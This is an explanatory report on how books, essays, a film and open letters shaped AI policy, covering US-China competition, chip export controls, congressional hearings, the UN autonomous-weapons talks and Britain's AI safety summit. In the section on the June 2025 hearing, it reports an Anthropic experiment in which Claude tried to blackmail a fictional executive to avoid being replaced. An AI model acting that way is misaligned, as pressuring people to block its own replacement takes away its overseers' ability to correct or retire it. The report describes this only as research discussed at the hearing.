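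Lee argued that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. Researchers, mostly in North America and Britain, had already made the big breakthrough, which was deep learning: programs that find patterns in very large sets of examples. What remained was to apply it to thousands of ordinary businesses, and for that a country needed four things:

- **Data.** Chinese people used their phones to pay for meals, bicycles and almost everything else, so Chinese companies knew more about what customers did. Lee compared China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil.
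- **Entrepreneurs.** Years of copying each other and cutting prices had made Chinese founders quick and ruthless.
- **Engineers.** A few geniuses mattered less than a large number of competent people. With much more data, he wrote, average engineers would usually beat a world-class researcher.
- **State support.** Chinese mayors subsidised AI companies and rebuilt roads for driverless cars, and they put up with waste that American voters would have punished.

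Lee concluded that China would soon match or overtake the United States in applying AI. He did not think the contest was mainly military. Much of the rest of his book is about unemployment, which he expected AI to cause in both countries.

Similar ideas were common in Washington by 2019, but the evidence that they came from Lee is thin. That June the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a separate body that advises Congress, held a hearing on Chinese AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that its researcher Helen Toner told the commissioners how much people and data mattered. Jeffrey Ding said that the United States led in foundational AI and that China had been better at adopting business applications. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, compared the two countries that year and put China ahead in data and adoption and the United States ahead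 in talent, research, development and hardware. This resembles Lee's account, but analysts could have got it from the same companies and statistics he used. Officials who feared China in 2018 could also point to its government's plan, published 14 months before his book.

### Chips

Lee's emphasis on data looks wrong for the systems that now matter most. Large language models learn from text, code and pictures, and records of lunch purchases are of little use to them. The age of discovery wasn't over either. In 2017, a year before Lee's book, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost every leading model since. These models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which Nvidia, an American company, designs and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes.

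Lee had acknowledged that the United States led in chips, and the AI commission emphasised this more than he had. In their letter, Schmidt and Work warned that a single plant 110 miles from China made most of the world's most advanced chips, and they proposed about $35 billion to revive American chipmaking. The commission also recommended restricting China's access to chipmaking machines. In September 2022, at a summit organised by Schmidt's new group, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the administration stopped sales to China of the best AI chips and the tools to make them.

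This influence on policy is better documented than that of Lee's book, and it came mostly from specialists in government and research centres. The best-known popular book on the subject, *Chip War* by the historian Chris Miller, came out three days before the export controls, too late to have prompted them.

By 2026 the controls were hurting Chinese companies but had not stopped them. In April Kyle Chan told the House committee on competition with China that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power because of the controls and because they had less money. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years with the $650 billion the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's problem is chips and has never been money, a remark the committee's chairman repeated, according to the South China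 Morning Post. Miller (2025) told senators to expect the United States and its partners to keep "a dramatic lead in computing power" for several years, although China was well ahead in supplying electricity.

Yet the best Chinese models were only some months behind the American ones in 2026, and they were the strongest that anyone could download. Chinese developers achieved this with far fewer chips, which supports what Lee wrote about engineers. He may also prove right about implementation. In August 2025 China's cabinet set targets for spreading AI through the whole economy and did not mention reaching superintelligence first. But Lee's own experience supports the argument that chips matter. In 2023 he founded a company to build large language models, and within two years it had given up training the biggest ones because of the cost.

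The argument about data continues. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026) held a hearing that April on how China acquires data at home and abroad.

### *Situational Awareness* and a new Manhattan Project

For Lee and the AI commission, the prize was a stronger economy and a better army. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner raised the stakes. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until the company dismissed him that April, and he set out his case in *Situational Awareness*, an online essay of 165 pages:

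1. The computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better methods made each unit of it about three times as effective. Together that is roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years.
2. A comparable increase had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschool child to that of a clever teenager. Another could plausibly produce, by 2027, a system able to do the work of an AI researcher.
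3. Companies could run millions of copies of it and fit a decade of progress into a year or less, which would lead to superintelligence.
4. A country with superintelligence could overwhelm any other military, and the laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them.
5. The US government would therefore end up running the effort itself, probably by 2027 or 2028. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

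Aschenbrenner also thought that nobody yet knew how to control a system much smarter than people, and he saw this as another reason to race. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could pause for some months at the most dangerous moment to work on safety, while one that was barely ahead would not dare to. Bostrom had used the same premise, that closely matched competitors neglect safety, to argue for collaboration. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if the leader does pause and its rival doesn't respond to the growing gap by taking more risks.

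In November 2024 the US-China Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its first recommendation to Congress. It proposed long-term contracts for AI companies and priority access to supplies, but no measures for keeping such a system under control. Only the timing and the Manhattan Project comparison link the recommendation to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and Altman had already suggested a Manhattan Project for AI to Musk in 2015. If the commissioners did take the idea from *Situational Awareness*, they left out its concern with control. Congress has not set up the programme. President Trump did compare the Genesis Mission, which he launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

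### The hearing of June 2025

The half that the commissioners left out reached Congress the next summer. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, John Moolenaar, opened a hearing on 25 June 2025 by announcing "a new Cold War" (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then played a clip from *The Matrix* of people fighting an army of machines, and repeated a story from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* about an OpenAI scientist who wanted a bunker. He said no AGI, American or Chinese, should be released until people knew it was safe.

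Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI, told the members that there were two races: the familiar contest with China for wealth and military power, and the race to superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" and borrowed Musk's phrase about summoning the demon to describe it. In his written testimony, Beall (2025) said this race "cannot be won – only survived" and that it might require a treaty. He was more careful when he spoke, leaving out both points and proposing a "narrow dialogue" with China.

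Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, linked winning the race more closely to safety. He said that winning was "necessary, but not sufficient", because the United States also had to get safety right. He described an experiment in which Anthropic's model, Claude, had tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China," he said, and he asked for stronger controls on chip exports, which would also have held back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

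Representative Dusty Johnson told the witnesses that they had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", and asked Clark whether safety would slow the country down. Clark replied that seat belts had helped to sell cars and that he saw no trade-off so far. But when Ro Khanna later asked whether outside checks on risky systems should be required, Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", and that it was too early to decide.

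Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that design their own successors, a step that both Aschenbrenner's forecast and *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April, depend on. Beall called this step the red line where the danger starts. Jill Tokuda asked whether China might lose control of its own systems, and whether that could endanger everyone. Two other members compared the race with China to the Manhattan Project. None of them named Aschenbrenner. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, described lawmakers as showing an awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier.

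However, the bills they discussed were mostly about China. Moolenaar had one to track exported chips, and he and Krishnamoorthi introduced another that day to keep Chinese and Russian models out of the federal government. Krishnamoorthi's bill on the safety of AGI was still in preparation. The following April, Representative Eli Crane asked another group of experts whether the race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Dave Min's website. In June 2026, President Trump told the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and lifted some of Biden's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

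### What Beijing was reading and writing

In September 2024 a Chinese government standards committee published a safety framework that listed, among future dangers, AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. Yet Americans who argue for speed often assume that China isn't worried about losing control of AI. At the June 2025 hearing the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken said he suspected, wrongly, that there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks.

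Beall recalled watching President Xi's New Year speech in 2018 and spotting *The Master Algorithm*, a popular account of machine learning by Pedro Domingos, on the shelf behind him. He took this as evidence that China's leaders were serious about AI, calling it "a very clear sign". A book on a shelf is weaker evidence than a quotation in a speech, and Beall could have cited something better, the national plan for AI that Xi's government had published five months before.

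What Chinese leaders had said and signed was better evidence. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. In April 2025, two months before the hearing, Xi told the Politburo that AI posed unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response. That September the standards committee issued a second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which again covered the loss of human control.

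The framework isn't binding, so it doesn't oblige any Chinese company to slow down. China also wants more say over international rules on AI, and warning about shared danger helps it make that case. But nine months before Beall testified, a Chinese government committee had put in writing the fear he wanted to discuss with Beijing. That makes it harder to argue that the United States must race because China would never talk about the risks.

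## Did a short film about killer drones move the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

Mark Beall wanted American and Chinese officials to discuss the dangers of AI. Since 2014, they had already been joining diplomats from dozens of countries at the United Nations in Geneva every year to discuss autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets without further human intervention. In November 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed the diplomats *Slaughterbots*, a film of under eight minutes in which tiny drones hunt down politicians and students. Millions of people watched it online, but it doesn't seem to have won over any government that was blocking a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules that month, and they still opposed them nine years later, when the members agreed to spend two more years working out a possible accord.

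### The letter of 2015

The talks began before the AI researchers' letter or the film. In February 2013 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch emailed Russell asking him to support a new campaign against "killer robots". Russell (2022) recalls being puzzled and suggesting a code of conduct for computer scientists instead. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started that spring. By the end of the year, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons.

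Stuart Russell was invited to speak at the UN talks in April 2015. Campaigners had been saying that autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away, but he told the delegates that all the components already existed. He also thought both sides worried too much about whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian. He argued that if nobody has to supervise each weapon, someone could release a million small drones from a shipping container at once, making them a cheap means of mass killing. Russell hoped this argument would appeal to governments' self-interest. It made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British.

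That July, Russell and other researchers made the argument publicly in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). They wrote that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades" and needed no rare materials. They warned that if one major power developed the weapons, others would follow, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and warlords. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". More than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking also signed and got much of the press attention. Other signatories included Demis Hassabis and 21 of his colleagues at DeepMind, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015).

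In September 2018 the European Parliament voted 566 to 47 for a resolution calling for negotiations on a ban. The resolution, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*, cited the letter along with a later one from 116 founders of technology companies. But the Parliament doesn't control EU member states' armies, and some of its reasons differed from the researchers'. The researchers were mainly afraid of weapons that worked, while the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, an official summary, mentions weapons that malfunction because of badly written code or a cyber-attack.

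### From *Terminator* to *Slaughterbots*

Russell decided to make a film after a very senior Pentagon official assured him at a meeting, "with a straight face", that autonomous weapons were not going to take over the world like Skynet. He told Crowder (2017) that if the official had no idea what the researchers were worried about, probably nobody else did either. Russell wrote a one-page outline, a production company turned it into a script, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

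The film opens with a chief executive on stage, selling a drone that recognises a face, dodges attempts to catch it and fires a small explosive charge into the target's skull. He boasts that nothing can stop it. Then unknown attackers use the drones to kill members of Congress and student activists. The drone is computer-generated, but many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real.

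In the interview, Russell used a piece of code to explain how the threat could scale. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same instructions for each customer, and software that selects people to kill could repeat its instructions for each target. Even unreliable drones could be effective, since an attacker could send several after each person. Russell thought a wartime crash programme could produce something like the film's drones in under two years.

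### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, published the best-known criticism a month later. He had led the Pentagon group behind the American policy on autonomy in weapons, and he now worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda that "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed. But he thought the film also required four unlikely things, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

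- Governments mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody has an effective defence against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists are able to launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". Armies were already working on ways to jam, shoot down and snare small drones, and even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also argued that a treaty could not keep crude versions from terrorists, because anyone could buy a hobby drone and download the software.

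Russell and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute replied in January 2018, and a blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reproduces passages from their reply. They pointed out that a manufacturer was already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small American drone that explodes on its target. They argued that once such drones could fly themselves, one operator could launch thousands, and production would soar. On defences, they recalled that the British shot down very few German bombers during the Blitz, despite having every reason to stop them.

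By February the two sides agreed about what engineers could build. In his last response (CNAS, 2018), Scharre wrote that their remaining disagreements had as much to do with politics and "how human institutions react to technology". The most important was over what a treaty could prevent. Russell did not expect one to stop a terrorist with a few drones. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that mass production was the real barrier, and that inspectors could look for it, as they do for chemical weapons. This is a good answer to Scharre's point about terrorists, but inspection would be harder than Russell suggested, because a factory can legally make a million piloted drones and a change of software could make them autonomous.

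In *Army of None*, published in the spring of 2018, Scharre worried more about accidents than massacres. Unlike a single soldier's misjudgment of a target, a flaw in an autonomous weapon could be repeated across a whole fleet before anyone noticed. Two countries' weapons could also react to each other as trading programs do in a stock market crash. He doubted that the major powers would accept a complete ban, and thought a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, or a general principle about human judgment, had better prospects.

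*Army of None* was widely read, but Scharre had already influenced American policy as an official. In 2012, more than five years before the book, the Pentagon adopted its directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats who argued along similar lines in Geneva were defending existing policy.

### What the delegations did

Russell showed the film on 13 November 2017, at an event the Campaign held alongside the first meeting of the CCW's group of governmental experts. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, the Campaign's own account, credits the film with "a slew of media coverage". It doesn't credit it with changing any country's position, although the Campaign had every reason to do so if it could. Its records also give a date for each of the 22 countries that supported a ban by February 2018:

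| Period | Countries that first supported a ban |
|---|---|
| Before the letter of July 2015 | 7 |
| Between the letter and the film | 12 |
| During the week of the film's release | 3 |

Two of the last three, Brazil and Iraq, declared their support on the day of the screening. Diplomats normally clear such statements with their governments in advance, so the film is very unlikely to have prompted them. Uganda followed four days later, but only the timing links its decision to the film. The letter could have helped persuade the 12 countries that came forward after it, but they did so over 17 months in which the Campaign was also lobbying them and the CCW was holding its own meetings.

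Russell recalls that after his presentation, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, since "such weapons cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years". In his 2022 essay, Russell says the film had the "pleasing side effect" of gradually getting newspapers to illustrate the subject with stills from it instead of pictures of the Terminator. But he doesn't name a government that the film persuaded, and he concludes that public outreach and his other methods had "yielded little progress so far".

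The CCW works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. In November 2017 the members agreed only to meet for ten more days the following year. UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, reported that in August 2018 Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed work on any new treaty or even a political declaration. The members endorsed non-binding principles in 2019.

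The Future of Life Institute tried again with a sequel, released on 30 November 2021 according to its campaign site, *The urgent fight to stop Slaughterbots*. The governmental experts began their last session of the year two days later. In mid-December, the CCW's review conference again agreed to keep talking without negotiating a treaty.

Joy Buolamwini had more success with a similar combination of expertise and a memorable demonstration. She could show that companies' products were failing on real people. Belfield pointed out that campaigners against autonomous weapons had no figures on the harm they caused, and wouldn't have any until armies used them. She could also embarrass companies one at a time, whereas Russell needed the agreement of every member of the CCW. AI researchers did better when they could threaten to withhold their cooperation. In 2018, a South Korean university promised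 not to develop autonomous weapons after about 50 researchers threatened to boycott it over its work with an arms company.

### Why the talks moved after 2021

Several governments changed their minds. In 2017 France and Germany argued that a ban was premature. By September 2025 both had joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), in which 39 members said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the experts' draft.

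The Red Cross is a more likely influence on that draft than the film. In 2021 it proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, with limits on the rest. This gave governments an option between a total ban and no rules, and the talks came to focus on a similar division between weapons to prohibit and weapons to regulate. In 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly asked for a treaty by 2026. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records that the chairman of the talks, a Dutch ambassador, mentioned their pressure for a quick result when he briefed other diplomats in Geneva. This is first-hand evidence that he felt the pressure, though he also had a formal mandate to finish by 2026.

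At a meeting in late 2019, Russell and his colleagues considered banning only autonomous weapons below a certain size. This would have ruled out swarms of small drones like those in the film but let the major powers keep autonomous submarines and aircraft. They took the idea from an 1868 declaration that banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. The drafts that governments later discussed dealt mostly with human control and the laws of war, and did not set rules based on a weapon's weight.

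War also made the subject more urgent. Weber traces governments' growing interest in autonomous weapons to the drones that Azerbaijan used against Armenian forces in 2020 and to the war in Ukraine. By 2023 Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to an estimate cited by Ferguson (2025), and it planned to make a million the next year. Armed drones hunting individual soldiers were no longer science fiction. But the war also gave armies a stronger reason to want autonomy. It probably helped keep the talks going and made the most important members less willing to make concessions.

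Both effects were visible in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed to start negotiating a treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute that paid for the film, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that governments would "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Russell had told Crowder in 2017 that a ban within ten years was less likely than not, and the new deadline falls after that period.

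The campaigners deserve some credit for the talks happening at all. Human Rights Watch and its allies put the weapons on the agenda, and AI researchers helped convince diplomats that the technology was real. *Slaughterbots* was a small part of that work. If Russell had never made it, the talks would probably have reached much the same point in 2026.

### The film's scenario in real wars

Russell, not the Russian ambassador, was right about the technology. In the year the ambassador spoke, a Turkish company unveiled the Kargu, a small exploding drone that can be set to find its own targets. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used such weapons in 2020 to hunt down retreating fighters. Russell describes these attacks as autonomous, but the panel did not establish that the Kargus chose their own targets or killed anyone.

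In Ukraine, operators now use cheap drones carrying explosives to chase individual soldiers, and Russian operators have hunted civilians in the city of Kherson. Scharre himself noted in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that several armed groups had launched mass drone attacks within a few weeks. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and released them against bombers on the ground. This attack was fairly close to Russell's shipping container scenario, although people were steering the drones and the targets were aircraft.

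The biggest difference from the film has been that people fly most of the drones. Russell had expected armies to need autonomy once they wanted to launch tens of thousands of drones, but Ukraine and Russia have used far more than that, mostly by training large numbers of pilots. They have added autonomy mainly because of jamming. When a drone loses its radio link close to a target, software can complete an attack that a person has already chosen. Campaigners told ABC News that armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but were not yet in wide use.

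Neither side was completely right about defences. Soldiers in Ukraine hang nets over roads and weld cages onto tanks, much like the chicken wire Scharre suggested, and these stop many drones. Yet drones still cause a large share of the casualties. Jamming worked well until both armies introduced drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The drones in the film would face defences too, but someone would probably soon find a way round them.

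No army or terrorist group is known to have released a swarm that recognises people's faces and kills them without further orders. The nearest thing to the film's automated selection of victims is an Israeli army program called Lavender. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that officers had used it to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, often checking a name for only about 20 seconds before approving a strike by conventional aircraft. The army replied that the program only helped analysts cross-check information.

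## How did essays and open letters lead to Britain's AI summit and safety institute?

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* arguing that companies were racing to build AI that could destroy humanity. Sixty-six days later the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce. By the end of the year Britain had held the first international summit on AI safety and turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. Essays and open letters helped persuade the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to talk about extinction in public. They called for governments to slow the companies down, but Sunak offered to test the companies' models instead.

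### *The Precipice* at the United Nations

British officials had come across the argument before. In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He thought the most likely cause was AI that escapes human control, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics, at one in thirty. He gave climate change and nuclear war about one in a thousand each. These were his own judgements, and he offered them mainly to show how he ranked the dangers.

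On 22 September 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord by name at the UN General Assembly. He compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old who has worked out how to unlock the drinks cabinet, and repeated Ord's line that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". The speech is unusually clear evidence that Ord's words reached a prime minister. However, Johnson used Ord's image to urge governments to cut emissions before a climate conference in Glasgow, and Ord considered climate change a hundred times less likely than AI to ruin humanity's future.

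On the same day, Johnson's government published a national AI strategy in which it said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. The date is the only link between that statement and Ord's book.

Ord had a more direct role in resilience policy, or how a government prepares for emergencies. In June 2021 he and two colleagues published *Future Proof* with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They wanted the government to appoint a chief risk officer and hire more people who understood AI. The government announced a new head of resilience in December 2022, but the Covid pandemic had already given ministers a strong reason to prepare better. The think tank itself may have mattered more, since by August 2023 it was arranging for its head of AI policy to spend a day a week in the department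 preparing the AI summit.

None of this had made preventing extinction a priority. In a March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, officials mentioned existential risk only in passing, as a high-impact but low-probability risk.

### Hogarth's essay and appointment

In an undated blog post, *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, Hogarth recommended the book to his friends and highlighted what he called a "terrifying point", that the most careful project is unlikely to win an arms race.

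He returned to this idea in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), which the *Financial Times* published on 13 April. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that develops by itself and can transform the world around it. He recalled an AI researcher telling him at a dinner that February that artificial general intelligence was "possible from now onwards". Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies and was alarmed by how few of their employees worked on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. In 2021 he had counted fewer than 100 people working on it at the leading laboratories, including about 2 percent of DeepMind's staff and 7 percent of OpenAI's.

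The essay doesn't name Bostrom. Hogarth took his main example from a lecture by Russell. In the example, the United Nations asks an AI system to make the oceans less acidic. The system finds a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

As a remedy, Hogarth imagined an "Island", a secure facility cut off from outside networks, where experts would do all the work on God-like AI. It would be illegal for anyone else to try to build it, and nothing could leave until the experts had proved it safe. He cited Cern, the European physics laboratory that governments run jointly, as a precedent. In the meantime, he wanted governments to control access to the most powerful chips and question the heads of AI laboratories under oath. He doubted governments would do much until a catastrophe alerted them to the danger.

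He was wrong about that. On 18 June the government named him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding and reported directly to the prime minister. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, lists his qualifications as the annual *State of AI* report he had co-written since 2018, his commercial experience and his industry connections, but does not mention the essay.

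Hogarth's move from author to official is therefore as well documented as it could be, but only the timing suggests that he owed the job to his essay. Ministers might have picked him anyway if they wanted an investor with friends in the laboratories. But they can't have missed his views, and a government that wanted to play down the risk of extinction would have chosen someone else. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) describes the essay as viral, and in Novara Media's *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think. Aaron Meets Ian Hogarth* (2023), four weeks before his appointment, he was still saying that political elites had ignored the danger.

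Hogarth also owned a small stake in Anthropic. He agreed to sell his shares in companies that build large models, and he took no salary.

### What changed Sunak's mind?

Hogarth's essay was one of several warnings that spring, and the order in which they came limits what each could have caused.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause |
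| 29 March | The British white paper treats existential risk as unlikely |
| 13 April | Hogarth's essay appears |
| 24 April | The government announces the taskforce |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton makes public his resignation from Google |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
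| 18 June | The government appoints Hogarth |

The March letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Hogarth signed it, but no laboratory paused and no government forced one to. The letter also attracted ridicule because some signatures were fake and some researchers it cited disagreed with it.

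Hinton was harder to ridicule because his research underlies most modern AI and he said he had left Google so that he could talk openly about the dangers. He told a conference that machines that had read Machiavelli would know how to manipulate people, so even if they couldn't pull levers, "they can certainly get us to pull levers", as STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported. There is no first-hand evidence that his resignation changed British policy. He later said that people in Downing Street had consulted him, but the advice he described was to introduce a universal basic income.

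The meeting of 24 May is better documented. Sunak and the three chief executives said in a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), that they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The extinction statement came out six days later.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a different account, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. They said Sunak asked the executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. All three did sign the extinction statement, but it was not published until after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it early, or the sources may have confused two conversations. The joint statement from the day of the meeting suggests that Sunak was already thinking about existential risk and that the extinction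 statement gave him a respectable way to talk about it.

Rishi Sunak shared the statement on Twitter, said the government was "looking very carefully" at it, and announced the summit eight days after it appeared. In October he said that when so many of AI's biggest developers were warning of these risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". This is first-hand evidence that the signatures influenced him, though politicians tend to explain their decisions in whatever way sounds best.

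Several causes other than essays and open letters could also explain the summit and the institute. ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation, and some of Sunak's advisers had known about it before the public did. In the summer of 2022, Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI board member, showed an early version to Matt Clifford, a British investor whom Sunak later chose to help prepare the summit, according to *Matt Clifford* (Clarke, 2025). Former prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague complained in a report quoted by DIGIT that the government's advisers had missed the technology behind ChatGPT until it "was headline news". Their report came out after Sunak had announced the summit, but it may have strengthened the case for an institute. Sunak also wanted Britain to matter in technology, and he told a London audience that it could be the "geographical home of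 global AI safety", according to UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce*.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who had studied how AI experts persuade governments, said that groups like his had been lobbying on existential risk for years. He thought the world had changed, and wasn't sure the groups had got any better at lobbying. This fits John Kingdon's concept of a policy window. ChatGPT probably opened it, and Hogarth and the signatories had an account of the problem ready. The letters reached every government, but few reacted as quickly as Britain's, which suggests that the people already around Sunak also made a difference.

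### One sentence, three speeches

The extinction statement is a single sentence calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It was easy to sign because it didn't specify how likely extinction was, how soon it might come or how it would happen. It also called for attention to both AI and nuclear war without claiming that AI is as dangerous.

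The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) dropped that distinction on the first day, describing the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". On 12 June, António Guterres told reporters that scientists and experts had called AI a threat to humanity's existence "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). His wording was closer to the headline than to the sentence the experts had signed.

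*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) criticizes the same passage for a different reason, pointing out that Guterres presented the statement as the view of experts in general, although experts were deeply divided over whether such AI was coming at all.

Guterres gave more attention to other dangers than to extinction. He spent most of that briefing on hate and lies online, and said that AI must not distract people from the damage digital technology was already doing. In July, in a Security Council debate that Britain had convened, he spoke at more length about terrorists, criminals and disinformation than about existential risk, and attributed the warning of that risk to AI's "creators themselves" (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres, 2023). He also announced an advisory board on AI, but the UN had planned something similar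 since 2020.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the one-sentence statement word for word on 13 September in her 2023 State of the Union address (von der Leyen, 2023). She then proposed a global panel on AI like the one that assesses climate science (ANSA, 2023). The panel was meant to help governments understand AI's effects on society, a much broader subject than extinction. The statement can't explain her Commission's proposal for a European AI law, which came two years earlier.

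Sunak quoted the sentence word for word on 26 October, but said in the same speech that losing control of AI was the most unlikely of the dangers and "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak, 2023). A government paper written for the summit found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, while the government's science office called one "highly unlikely", according to City AM's *No10*.

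Sunak and von der Leyen repeated the sentence accurately, and Guterres exaggerated it. All three used it to argue for new bodies to study AI or advise on it, and none asked the laboratories to stop.

### Bletchley and its critics

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named deliberate misuse and problems of control as possible causes, but did not use the word "extinction". They also backed an international scientific report on AI chaired by Bengio, the second signatory of the letters to take an official role.

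Critics thought AI companies had set the summit's agenda. More than a hundred trade unions, charities and researchers signed a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity, because the organisers had invited large technology firms and left out most of the people AI was already affecting. Mhairi Aitken, who studies the ethics of AI at the Alan Turing Institute, argued that even the term "frontier" AI helped the industry. If the danger lies in models that only a few companies can build, those companies have to be included in the discussions. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* adds that Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later.

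Clifford answered the charge of narrowness by telling MPs that the agenda had included bias, discrimination, misinformation and election interference, and that the organisers considered them all safety issues, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. He was right about the agenda, but he didn't address the complaint about the guest list. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, acknowledged the criticism of both the agenda and the guest list but still thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

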